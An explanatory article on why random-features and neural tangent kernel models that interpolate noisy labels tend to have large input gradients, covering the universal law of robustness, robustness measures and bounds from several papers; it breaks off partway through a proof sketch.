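# Why random-features and tangent-kernel models that fit noisy data are sensitive to small input changes

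## What are random-features and tangent-kernel models, and how is their robustness measured?

Random-features models and tangent-kernel models are simplified versions of a neural network with a single hidden layer. Like the network, they are nonlinear in their input, but they are linear in the parameters that training adjusts. Training them is therefore linear regression, and the trained model has an explicit formula. Researchers use that formula to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to change a model's output by a large amount.

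Theorems published since 2021 connect this fragility to noise in the training data. Many random-features and tangent-kernel models that fit noisy labels change their output sharply when the input changes slightly, though some tangent-kernel models stay stable. The outcome depends on details such as which weights training adjusts and what the network computes before training, and on which of several measures of robustness a researcher uses.

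### The two-layer network and its linear versions

A two-layer network takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and returns

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to k.

Each of the k hidden neurons takes the dot product of x with a weight vector wⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The output weights vⱼ then combine the results. Common activations in this literature include tanh, the square t², and the ReLU, which returns t for positive t and 0 otherwise. The network has k(d + 1) weights. Because the output depends nonlinearly on the hidden weights through σ, the training error is not convex in those weights, and its minima are hard to characterize.

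A random-features model removes this difficulty by drawing the hidden-layer vectors wⱼ at random, keeping them fixed, and fitting only the output weights. The model is then linear in the features Φ(x) = (σ(w₁·x), …, σ(wₖ·x)) and has p = k trainable parameters.

A tangent-kernel model (or NTK model, for "neural tangent kernel") trains the hidden weights but replaces the network with its first-order expansion in them. If wⱼ moves by a small vector aⱼ, the output of neuron j changes by roughly σ′(wⱼ·x)(aⱼ·x), where σ′ is the derivative of σ. This change is linear in aⱼ, with coefficients σ′(wⱼ·x)x. Collecting the coefficients over all neurons gives the feature vector x ⊗ σ′(Wx), where W is the matrix with rows wⱼ. Each of the k neurons contributes d features, so the total number of features is p = kd.

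*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) derives both models by expanding a two-layer network in all its weights at once. The expansion is the sum of the network's output at initialization, a term linear in the random features σ(wⱼ·x), and a term linear in the tangent-kernel features σ′(wⱼ·x)x. The robustness theorems mostly treat the two sets of features separately. With d = k = 1,000, the random-features model has a thousand parameters and the tangent-kernel model of the same width has a million.

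### What gradient descent finds

Any such linear model has a kernel, K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), which measures how similar the features of two inputs are. With suitable normalization, the sum over random neurons approaches an average over the weight distribution as the width k grows. For the ReLU and inputs of length 1, *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) gives the limits in terms of t = x·x′. Up to a constant factor, they are (t·arccos(−t) + √(1 − t²))/π for random features and t·arccos(−t)/π for the tangent kernel. Both depend only on the angle between the two inputs.

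Suppose now that there are n training inputs, the rows of a matrix X, with labels collected in a vector Y. Let Φ without an argument stand for the n × p matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training inputs. Training minimizes the squared error ‖Φθ − Y‖² over the parameters θ. If the n feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires p ≥ n, some θ reproduces every label exactly. This is interpolation. With p larger than n there are infinitely many such θ, and gradient descent started at θ₀ converges to one in particular:

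θ* = θ₀ + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹(Y − f(X, θ₀)).

The matrix ΦΦᵀ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Multiplying the formula for θ* by Φ gives Φθ* = Y, so θ* interpolates the data. The gradient of the squared error is 2Φᵀ(Φθ − Y), a combination of the training feature vectors, so each gradient descent step changes θ by a vector in their span. Any two interpolating solutions differ by a vector orthogonal to that span, so gradient descent from θ₀ can reach only one of them, θ*. By the Pythagorean theorem, θ* is the interpolating solution nearest to θ₀. When θ₀ = 0, θ* is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly.

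If the model returns zero for every input before training, the trained function is f(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Y. This function is linear in the labels Y, so their noise adds a separate term to it.

A random-features model starts with zero output if its output weights start at zero. For the tangent kernel, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, duplicate the hidden layer with the same random weights and set the output weights to +1 in one half and −1 in the other. The two halves then cancel, and p is 2kd. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, use the same method for deeper networks and call it "mirror initialization". Without such cancellation, the trained model computes f₀(x) plus a fitted correction, where f₀ is the initial random function. The correction compensates for f₀ at the training inputs but need not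 cancel it elsewhere.

### Lazy and rich training

The linear models say something about an actual network only if the network stays close to its expansion. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the network and its linearization, started from the same weights, follow nearly the same path until training stops. For the squared error they show that this happens when

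‖f₀ − y*‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖² ≪ 1.

Here f₀ − y* is the gap between the initial output and the target, and Df₀ and D²f₀ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Multiplying the network's output by a constant α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio shrinks like 1/α as long as the initial gap stays bounded. This is because, when α is large, the weights only have to move slightly to reach the labels, and over such a small distance the network is nearly linear in its weights.

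Width alone therefore does not make a network lazy. For a two-layer network with a factor α(k) in front of the sum over its k neurons, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected ratio by the sum of two terms, of order 1/√k and 1/(kα(k)). Both terms vanish as the network widens if the factor is 1/√k, so training becomes lazy. If the factor is 1/k, the second term does not vanish, and the weights can keep moving however wide the network is. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on labels generated by a three-neuron network, starting from either small or large random weights. Both networks fitted the data, but only the one that started from small weights recovered the directions of the three neurons, and test error grew with the size of the initial weights.

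In rich training, or feature learning, the hidden weights move enough to adapt the features to the task, unlike in lazy training. *Get rich quick* and *From Lazy to Rich*, both from 2024, characterize rich training by a tangent kernel that changes during training. In a *Get rich quick* experiment on a two-layer ReLU network, small initial weights led to rich training and large ones to lazy training, but the relative size of the two layers' initial weights could shift the network between regimes even when the overall scale was small. *From Lazy to Rich* also treats both the absolute and the relative scale of the weights as causes of the regime. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes a spectrum of "richness", with kernel-like training at one end.

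In an intermediate regime, the trained function still includes a contribution from the random initialization. This happens in a lazy network whose initial output has not been cancelled. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, analyse this regime alongside the others and find that the contribution from initialization can make the trained model less robust.

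Conclusions about lazy models may not carry over to practical networks. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition lost accuracy when forced into the lazy regime, and they thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on hard tasks.

### Label noise and memorization

Label noise is the part of a label that the input does not determine. In the simplest model, y = g(x) + z, where g is the true function and z is random with mean zero. No function of x can predict z for a new input, so the expected squared error on new data has a floor, called the Bayes risk. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give this floor as the average variance of y given x. When z has the same variance ζ² for every input, the floor is ζ².

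A model's training error can fall below the lowest attainable test error, because the model can fit the noise in the training data. Dohmatob uses this gap to define memorization. A model ε-memorizes a dataset if its mean squared training error is at most ε, and it simply memorizes the dataset if that error is at most half the lowest attainable test error. The choice of one half is a convention, and any other fixed fraction would work. He assumes throughout that the lowest attainable test error is positive, so that there is noise to fit.

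If the noise has standard deviation 0.2, the floor is 0.04, and the true function g would have a training error of about 0.04 on a large sample. A model with a training error of 0.02 or less therefore meets the definition of memorization, and it can reach that error only by fitting part of the noise. An interpolating model, which has zero training error, is the extreme case. Memorization here refers to the average error over a dataset. It does not imply that the model has stored any particular example in retrievable form, which is what the word often means for language models.

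### Three ways to measure robustness

The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)|/‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. It measures how steep f is at its steepest point, even if data never occur there.

The Sobolev seminorm averages over the data instead. It is the root mean square length of the gradient of f with respect to its input:

S(f) = (E‖∇f(x)‖²)^½.

Dohmatob assumes inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and counts only the part of the gradient along the sphere. The seminorm S(f) never exceeds the Lipschitz constant, so a lower bound on S(f) is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

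Bombari and colleagues measure robustness by the sensitivity at an input z not used in training, ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖. Multiplying by the length of z makes the measure independent of the input's units. Scaling all inputs by a factor c and adjusting the model to match divides the gradient by c, so the product stays the same.

A first-order expansion connects the gradient to adversarial examples. For a small perturbation Δ,

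|f(z + Δ) − f(z)| ≈ |∇f(z)·Δ| ≤ ‖Δ‖·‖∇f(z)‖,

with equality when Δ points along the gradient. An adversary who may change the input by a fraction δ of its length can thus change the output by about δ times the sensitivity. Consider a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, for which d = 3,072, and a model trained on labels of +1 and −1. If the sensitivity is 50, a perturbation of 2 per cent of the input's length can change the output by about 1, enough to take a prediction from +1 to 0. If the sensitivity is 1, the same perturbation achieves 0.02.

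Most of this is due to the direction of the perturbation. For a random perturbation of the same length, the component along the gradient is typically only 1/√d of that length, here about 1/55, so it would change the more sensitive model's output by roughly 0.02. Bombari and colleagues therefore treat stability under random perturbations as a weaker property and do not consider results about it comparable with their own.

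Dohmatob and Bietti prove the corresponding statement for averages. Suppose that for each input, an adversary picks the perturbation of length at most δ that changes the model's output most. The root mean square of these changes, divided by δ, converges to S(f) as δ goes to zero.

A small Lipschitz constant guarantees stability everywhere, but a large one does not imply that a function is sensitive at typical inputs. A function can be flat at almost every input and very steep in a region so small that data practically never fall there. Its Lipschitz constant is then huge, although the function is stable in practice. Dohmatob and Bietti give a less contrived example, the quadratic function f(x) = ½xᵀBx with standard Gaussian inputs, whose typical length is √d. Its Sobolev seminorm is ‖B‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of B. Its Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius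 √d is √d times the largest singular value of B. If B has rank one, the Lipschitz constant is √d times the seminorm, or 100 times when d = 10,000.

The seminorm has a milder form of the same weakness. It is a mean square, so rare inputs where the model is very steep can still dominate it. Bombari and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a bound on the sensitivity that holds with high probability at a new test input.

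### What a first-order measure leaves out

The gradient describes f only very near an input, but an adversary can move the input a definite distance, over which the gradient may change. Hou and colleagues therefore define the adversarial risk as the expected value of the largest |f(x′) − g(x)|² over all x′ within a fixed distance r of the test input x, where g is again the true function. At r = 0 this is the ordinary expected squared error relative to g. The adversarial risk also includes the model's error, whereas a test of sensitivity alone would pass any constant function, however inaccurate, because its gradient is zero everywhere.

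The two approaches can disagree, particularly about interpolating models. Suppose a function follows the truth closely except for a spike of width w at each training input, whose height h is just enough to reach the noisy label. Each spike has a slope of about h/w and occupies a share of the input space of order wᵈ, so it adds about h²wᵈ⁻² to S(f)². For d > 2 this vanishes as the spikes narrow. Such a function can interpolate noisy labels while adding very little to the seminorm, so the lower bounds on S(f) apply to particular classes of model, not to all functions. An adversary with a fixed radius finds a spike whenever a training input lies within reach, which becomes common when the dimension is fixed and n grows. Hou and colleagues prove this kind of result for a "spiky" kernel estimator from earlier work, showing that its ordinary error goes to zero but its adversarial risk becomes infinite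 after a finite training time. They also show that the minimum-norm NTK interpolator is vulnerable by their measure.

In classification, a perturbation does harm only if it changes the predicted class. For a classifier that predicts the sign of f, the distance from z to the decision boundary is, to first order, |f(z)|/‖∇f(z)‖. A steep function whose outputs are large in magnitude may therefore be harder to attack than a flat one whose outputs are close to zero.

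Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, measured robustness by the accuracy that remains under attack. Kernel machines (models of the form Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ)) kept more of their accuracy than neural networks with standard training, by up to 40 percentage points in some multiclass tasks. The study also used attacks that need only the model's outputs, because a gradient-based attack can fail when gradients are uninformative, even if an adversarial example exists nearby. These findings compare model types on given datasets, so they do not contradict theorems about how fast a kernel model's gradient grows with n and d, but they are a reason not to equate a large gradient with a high error rate.

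### Putting the results on one scale

The main theoretical papers scale their inputs differently, so the same number can mean different things in each. The table converts their measures to sensitivity.

| Work | Inputs | Reported quantity | Conversion to sensitivity | What counts as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob | length 1 | S(f), gradient along the sphere | none needed; S(f) is the root mean square sensitivity along the sphere | bounded as n and d grow |
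| Bombari and colleagues | length √d | √d·‖∇f(z)‖ at a test input z | none needed | bounded as n and d grow |
| Dohmatob and Bietti | Gaussian, length about √d | S(f)² divided by S(g)² for the target g | multiply the square root of the ratio by √d·S(g) | ratio at or below about 1 |

The universal law of robustness gives a lower bound of order √(nd/p) on the Lipschitz constant of models that fit noisy data. It assumes inputs of length 1 and needs no conversion either, but it concerns sensitivity at the worst input.

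Here, a model is robust if its sensitivity at typical test inputs stays bounded as n and d grow, for labels of constant size. Dohmatob and Bietti report a ratio based on a different standard, that the model be no more sensitive than the function it is meant to learn. Their target is g(x) = xᵀBx minus a constant, with S(g)² = 4‖B‖²_F and variance 2‖B‖²_F. If the target has variance 1, its sensitivity is about √(2d), so a model that learned it perfectly would have a ratio of 1 and still fail the first standard.

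This also holds for targets that aren't quadratic. For inputs uniform on the unit sphere, the Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of any smooth function f by S(f)²/(d − 1), so a function with bounded seminorm varies by only about 1/√d between typical inputs. The absolute standard suits problems with a weak learnable signal, such as Dohmatob's example with labels w₀·x plus noise and ‖w₀‖ ≤ 1, where the signal has variance of at most 1/d. A model cannot both learn a strong signal and meet that standard.

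## Why does fitting noisy labels force a large gradient?

The effect already appears in ordinary linear regression, where one can calculate the gradient by hand. The general theorems instead use a counting argument that covers almost any parametrized model.

### Linear regression on pure noise

The linear model f(x) = w·x has gradient w at every input, so its sensitivity and its Lipschitz constant both equal the length of w. Suppose the n training inputs have length 1 and random directions in d dimensions, with d greater than n, and the labels are pure noise with mean zero and variance ζ². The shortest w that fits the labels exactly is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y, where the rows of X are the inputs and Y is the vector of labels. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) begins its analysis with this solution.

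To find its length, write w = y₁u₁ + … + yₙuₙ, where uᵢ is the shortest vector whose dot product is 1 with xᵢ and 0 with every other training input. Since uᵢ is orthogonal to the other inputs, it can only use the part of xᵢ that lies outside their span. The other n − 1 inputs span n − 1 of the d dimensions, which leaves a part of xᵢ with a squared length of about 1 − n/d. A vector along that part needs a squared length of about 1/(1 − n/d) for its dot product with xᵢ to reach 1. The labels are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms in ‖w‖² average to zero, and

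‖w‖² ≈ ζ²n/(1 − n/d).

With n = 500, d = 1,000 and ζ = 1, the squared length of w is about 1,000, so its length is about 32. An adversary can therefore change the output by 1 by shifting an input 1/32 along the direction of w, which is about 3 per cent of the input's length. The output at a new input is typically about 1 in size too, because a random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√d along w.

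Adding dimensions shortens w only to a limited extent. With 5,000 dimensions its length is still about 24, and it never falls below √500, or about 22. In very high dimension the inputs are almost orthogonal, so w is a sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors of length about ζ, and its length is about ζ√n. As d falls towards n, each input lies almost entirely in the span of the others, and the length of w grows without limit.

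If the labels are a learnable signal w₀·x plus noise, with ‖w₀‖ ≤ 1, the signal contributes at most 1 to the length of w. With ζ = 0.2 in the example above, the noise contributes about 6.3, so most of the sensitivity still comes from the noise.

The model also doesn't have to fit the labels exactly for its gradient to be large. Dohmatob proves that if a linear model's training error is below the noise variance by an amount η, its gradient is at least of order η√n.

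### The general argument

A nonlinear model could in principle fit the noise with a smaller gradient, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021) show in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that this takes many parameters. Their argument starts from the fact that a smooth function of high-dimensional data is nearly constant.

In precise form, this property is called isoperimetry. A data distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L,

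P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Gaussian inputs and inputs uniform on a sphere or a hypercube have this property, with c of order 1 when the inputs are scaled to length about 1. On 1,000-dimensional inputs, a function with L = 1 typically stays within about 0.03 of its mean. A function needs L of about √d, or 32, to vary by about 1 between typical inputs, and the linear model had an L of about that size.

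Now let the labels be random signs, and choose a function f before drawing the data. If f has a mean of zero or more, then to fit the labels it must lie at least 1 below its mean at every input labelled −1. Isoperimetry bounds the probability that this happens at a single input by about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. Roughly half of the n inputs are labelled −1, so the probability that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the mean is negative, the same argument applies to the inputs labelled +1.

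The trained function f depends on the data, so the bound has to hold for every function that training could produce. For a class of N functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless log N is at least of order nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least of order √(nd/log N).

A model with p real-valued parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but a covering bound reduces them to a finite number. Suppose each parameter lies in a bounded range and small changes in the parameters change the function only slightly. A grid with M values per parameter then contains a close approximation to every function in the class. The grid has N = Mᵖ points, so log N = p·log M, and L must be at least of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor.

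The argument extends to labels y = g(x) + z, which mix signal g(x) and noise z, and to models f that fit them only partly. The training error is the average of (z + g − f)², which expands to the average of z², minus twice the average of z(f − g), plus the average of (f − g)². On a large sample, the average of z² is close to ζ² and the average of zg is close to zero. If the training error is ζ² − η, the average of zf must therefore be about η/2 or more. Bubeck and Sellke use η/4 to allow for sampling fluctuations. So a model whose training error is below the noise level correlates with the noise. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is a constant plus variations of size L/√d. Its correlation with n independent noise values is typically only of order 1/√n from the constant and L/√(nd) from the variations. The same counting argument over the function class then applies.

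Isoperimetry brings the dimension into the bound. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) compares it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded function on any data distribution but ignores the Lipschitz constant. With Hoeffding's inequality alone, the count gives only the classical requirement that p be at least of order n. Isoperimetry gives a stronger bound when L is below √(d/c), raising the requirement to nd/L².

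The Poincaré inequality is a weaker condition, because it bounds only the variance of f and controls large deviations less tightly. According to Bubeck and Sellke, it would lead to a lower bound of order n√d/p. When p exceeds n, this bound is √(p/n) times smaller than √(nd/p), and it would stop forcing a large gradient at about n√d parameters instead of nd.

### The 2020 conjecture for two-layer networks

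The research began with a narrower conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks fitting n data points, with inputs uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions and random ±1 labels. They conjectured that any such network with k neurons has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), and that some networks attain this value for every k from about n/d, the fewest neurons that can fit the data, to about n. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, about 100 neurons can fit the labels, but the conjecture implies a Lipschitz constant of at least order 10. Keeping the constant of order 1 would take about 10,000 neurons, one for each data point.

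At the upper end of the range, a simple network attains the value. In high dimension, random inputs are far apart, so the neuron 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other training input. A sum of n such neurons, each multiplied by its label, fits the data. The regions where the neurons are active do not overlap, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 10 for any n and d. For intermediate widths, Bubeck and colleagues assigned each neuron a group of n/k inputs, which gave a Lipschitz constant of order n/k, up to a logarithm, instead of √(n/k). Near the lower end, they reached the conjectured value with power activations of even degree, for approximate fits and particular relations between n and d.

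The lower bound has been proved in special cases. When n ≥ d, any network that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(d/k), which matches the conjecture if n is comparable to d. The proof pairs each input labelled +1 with one labelled −1. Somewhere on the line between the two, f must be steep enough to get from +1 to −1. But the gradient of a network with k neurons always lies in the span of its k hidden weight vectors, and this span contains only about k/d of the squared distance between two random inputs. Only movement within the span changes f, so the gradient must be larger to produce the same change. The weights may depend on the data, but with at least d pairs, no choice of k directions captures much more than k/d of the squared distance, averaged over the pairs.

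For the square activation without bias terms, they found a bound of order √(nd)/k, which is stronger than the conjectured one. For polynomial activations of degree q, their bound is √(n/d^(q−1)), which agrees with the conjecture only at widths of order d^(q−1). They also proved that, for networks without bias terms and with activations of slope at most 1, the product of the output weights' length and the hidden weight matrix's largest singular value is at least √(n/k). But this product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the result does not imply a lower bound on the constant itself.

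Experiments with batch-normalized ReLU networks trained on random labels measured the largest gradient at 1,000 random test points. Across many combinations of n, d and k, this gradient grew linearly with √(n/k). With n fixed at 10,000 and d rising from 10 to 5,000, it stayed roughly constant for k = n and grew in proportion to √d for k = 10n/d. These results describe only the networks that one optimizer found, whereas the conjectured lower bound covers every network that fits the data. The largest gradient at random points can also be far below the Lipschitz constant.

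Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, proved a bound with the conjectured dependence on n and k for networks with limited weights. If the vector of output weights has length at most A and each hidden weight vector has length at most B, the Lipschitz constant is at least a constant times √(n/k)/(AB). They derived the bound from the Rademacher complexity of this class of networks, which is at most AB√(k/n). Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best function in a class can match random signs on n inputs.

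The factor AB greatly weakens this result, which Husain and Balle present as a resolution of the conjecture for bounded weights. A class that can fit random labels matches random signs almost perfectly, so its Rademacher complexity is of order 1. This requires AB to be at least of order √(n/k). The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is then at most of order 1, however few neurons the network has.

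### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers any class of functions with p parameters, including deep networks. It has three main conditions:

- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and the function changes in a controlled way when they change.
- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of not too many such distributions.
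- The labels contain noise, with average variance ζ² > 0.

With high probability, every function in the class whose training error is at most ζ² − η then has

Lip(f) ≥ (η/ζ)·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms. A bounded Lipschitz constant therefore requires p of order nd, which is d times as many parameters as plain interpolation needs. A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so the bound becomes √(n/k), as in the 2020 conjecture. The theorem does not prove that conjecture in full, because the conjecture places no limit on the weights.

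Some limit on parameter size is necessary in general, because a single real number of unlimited size can encode a list of functions, so a one-parameter class can contain a smooth fit for every possible labelling. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter. It fits at least three quarters of n random labels, for n up to about 2ᵈ/100, with a Lipschitz constant of order at most d^1.5. For large n, the law would have required a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd), which is exponentially large in d. The construction relies on a very complicated activation function that nobody has written down, so it has little bearing on practical networks.

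The condition on the data allows for data on certain curved surfaces of lower dimension, and the law then holds with the dimension of the surface in place of d. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p, up to a logarithmic factor. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the bound unless the large network was exponentially large.

The dependence on n, d and p cannot be improved for parametrized models in general. A function with a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each training input fits every label, has a bounded Lipschitz constant and takes n(d + 1) numbers to specify. For smaller p, projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions before placing the bumps gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p).

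Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with robust-training experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, then nd, the number of images times that dimension, is between about 1 and 10 million. Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, and estimated that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters.

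They describe this comparison as highly speculative. It uses accuracy under attack in place of the Lipschitz constant and treats a few per cent of test error as label noise. The range of effective dimensions alone lets the prediction vary tenfold, and the comparison leaves out the theorem's constants, which are far from 1.

### Extensions since 2022

Later work has relaxed most of the conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, drops the assumption of isoperimetry. For general distributions on a bounded set, *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives the lower bound as order n^(1/d), regardless of the number of parameters. The bound grows with n because many of the n points have a neighbour at a distance of about n^(−1/d), and their noisy labels still differ by a fixed amount. For 10,000 points in two dimensions, the bound is of order 100. For a dataset with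 the size and pixel count of MNIST, n^(1/d) is only about 1.01, so the bound is very weak in high dimension.

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) extends the law from squared error to Bregman divergences. These losses measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and include common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers more kinds of data, including dependent samples, as in a Markov chain, and models with several outputs. For these models, the general bound on the Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of the square root of the number of outputs, but this factor disappears if the noise is independent of the input.

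*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* gives explicit constants, which show that the bound is loose. The multi-output version has a factor of η/512. Even at η = 1, the ratio under the square root, which corresponds to nd/p, must exceed about 260,000 for the lower bound to exceed 1. The law is therefore useful for understanding how robustness scales with n, d and p, but not for choosing a minimum size for a particular network.

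The preprint *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) claims to prove the original conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for the ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation, with no limit on the weights. Unbounded parameters have no finite covering, so Shmalo covers the functions instead. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with creases along hyperplanes. At a point that lies on only one crease, the slope jumps by exactly that crease's coefficient, and no other neuron can cancel the jump. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump by more than 2L, so L limits every coefficient, however large the original weights were.

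The proof depends on creases, so it does not apply to smooth activations such as tanh. For general Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proves the conjectured bound only for networks of up to three neurons, with some restrictions on the dimension.

### A necessary condition, not a sufficient one

All these theorems limit how robust a model that fits noise can be, but none implies that training comes close to that limit. Suppose we add 10 million parameters, each multiplied by zero, to the linear model with n = 500 and d = 1,000. Then √(nd/p) falls from about 22 to about 0.2, but the trained function doesn't change and its gradient still has length 32.

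Adding useful parameters can also fail to reduce sensitivity. Bombari and colleagues criticize the universal law for not distinguishing between models. They prove that a broad class of random-features models stays sensitive however many neurons it has, while tangent-kernel models with even activations reach the law's lower bound of order √(nd/p). Ordinary linear regression also reaches this order when d is well above n, but p equals d, so the bound is √n and adding dimensions cannot lower it.

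The law also bounds the gradient only at the function's steepest point. No similar bound holds in general for the mean squared gradient. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit every label with narrow spikes and still have an exponentially small mean squared gradient. The Poincaré inequality does not rule out such functions, because their variance is also tiny. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* leaves open how to obtain a law for local measures of robustness.

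Dohmatob still obtains lower bounds on the Sobolev seminorm for several random-features and tangent kernels by considering only weighted sums of the kernel functions K(xᵢ, x). This class includes the minimum-norm interpolator. The network's architecture fixes the shape of K, so these sums cannot form arbitrarily narrow spikes.

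## Can a tangent-kernel model interpolate and still be robust?

Some tangent-kernel models fit every noisy label and still have bounded sensitivity. Bombari and colleagues proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for networks that use an even activation function such as the square, start with zero output, and have at least as many hidden neurons as training samples. But when the inputs are uniform on a sphere, such a model learns almost nothing beyond a constant at the sample sizes the guarantee covers.

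### A lower bound that falls with width

Dohmatob considers tangent-kernel models whose width k is proportional to d and at most of order n. He proves that, with high probability, every weighted sum of the kernel functions K(xᵢ, x) with training error ε satisfies

S(f) ≥ (ε* − ε)·√(n/k),

up to constants and logarithms, where ε* is the lowest attainable test error. Since p = kd, the ratio n/k equals nd/p, so the bound has the same order as the universal law's √(nd/p). But it applies to the mean squared gradient, whereas the universal law concerns only the steepest point.

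The bound comes from the length of the parameter vector θ in the model f(x) = θ·Φ(x). By standard generalization theory for kernel methods, fitting part of the noise requires θ to have length at least about (ε* − ε)·√(n/E‖Φ(x)‖²). A long θ makes f vary between inputs, because the variance of f is at least λ‖θ‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. By the Poincaré inequality, S(f)² is at least d − 1 times the variance of f. Together, these steps give a lower bound on S(f) of order (ε* − ε)·√(ndλ/E‖Φ(x)‖²).

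The p eigenvalues of the covariance matrix sum to at most E‖Φ(x)‖², so λ is at most E‖Φ(x)‖²/p. This argument therefore cannot give a bound above order √(nd/p), whatever the features are. Dohmatob shows that tangent-kernel features come within a constant factor of this maximum.

Dohmatob also proves the √(n/k) bound for the minimum-norm interpolator with ReLU, tanh and absolute-value activations, when k is at most of order d, d is at most of order n, and kd exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. In experiments with d = 50, k = 40 and up to about 3,000 samples, the seminorm grew roughly linearly with √(n/k) away from certain critical sample sizes. For every activation he tried, it spiked near n = 2,000, where n equals kd and the model has just enough parameters to interpolate. He attributes such peaks to a nearly singular kernel matrix. Any guarantee of robustness therefore requires kd to be well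 above n.

### Why the infinite-width bound is larger

Dohmatob also proves a lower bound on S(f) for tangent-kernel models with infinitely many neurons, when n is below d. This bound is of order √n, while the finite-width bound √(n/k) tends to zero as k grows. The two bounds are compatible because the true sensitivity can be far above √(n/k). For n = 500 and d = k = 1,000, √(n/k) is about 0.7 and √n is about 22.

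The ReLU shows how the gap arises. For inputs of length 1, its infinite-width tangent kernel is t·arccos(−t)/π with t = x·x′, which equals

t/2 + t·arcsin(t)/π.

The term t/2 is half the kernel of ordinary linear regression. When n is well below d, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, and the minimum-norm interpolator fits about half of each label through this linear term, so its gradient is of order √n, as in linear regression. The finite-width argument does not account for this because it relies on λ, which describes the direction in parameter space that changes the function least. Linear functions correspond to directions that change it much more, and a minimum-norm solution gives more weight to those directions.

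The √n theorem requires the kernel to have a linear part, meaning a nonzero slope at t = 0. ReLU and tanh meet this condition, but the absolute value doesn't because its tangent kernel is proportional to t·arcsin(t), which behaves like t² near zero. ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value, so removing its linear part leaves an even activation to which the theorem doesn't apply.

### A matching upper bound for even activations

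Bombari and colleagues take inputs of length √d with mean zero and the concentration property that the universal law also uses. The activation must be nonlinear and even, with a derivative that changes at a bounded rate. The square and the cosine qualify, but the absolute value does not, because its derivative jumps at zero. The network's initial output is zero, n is smaller than kd by more than a power of log n, and k is at most of order d. The labels can be anything of typical size 1, noisy or not. Then, with high probability, the sensitivity at a new input is at most of order

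log k · (1 + √(n/k)) · √(n/k).

When k is at least n, the middle factor is at most 2, so the bound becomes log k·√(n/k). This matches the universal law's lower bound up to the logarithm. Sensitivity stays bounded if k exceeds n by a factor of about (log k)². Because k is at most of order d, this guarantee only covers datasets with fewer samples than dimensions, up to a constant.

For k below n, the upper bound is of order (n/k)·log k, while Dohmatob's lower bound is of order √(n/k). If n is 100 times k, these are 100·log k and 10, ignoring constants. Because the bounds are so far apart, the true order in this range remains unclear.

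#### How the proof works

The gradient of the trained model at a test input z is G·K⁻¹Y. Here K is the n × n kernel matrix, and column i of G is the gradient of K(z, xᵢ) with respect to z. The gradient's length is at most ‖G‖·‖K⁻¹‖·‖Y‖, where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. Bombari and colleagues bound each factor separately.

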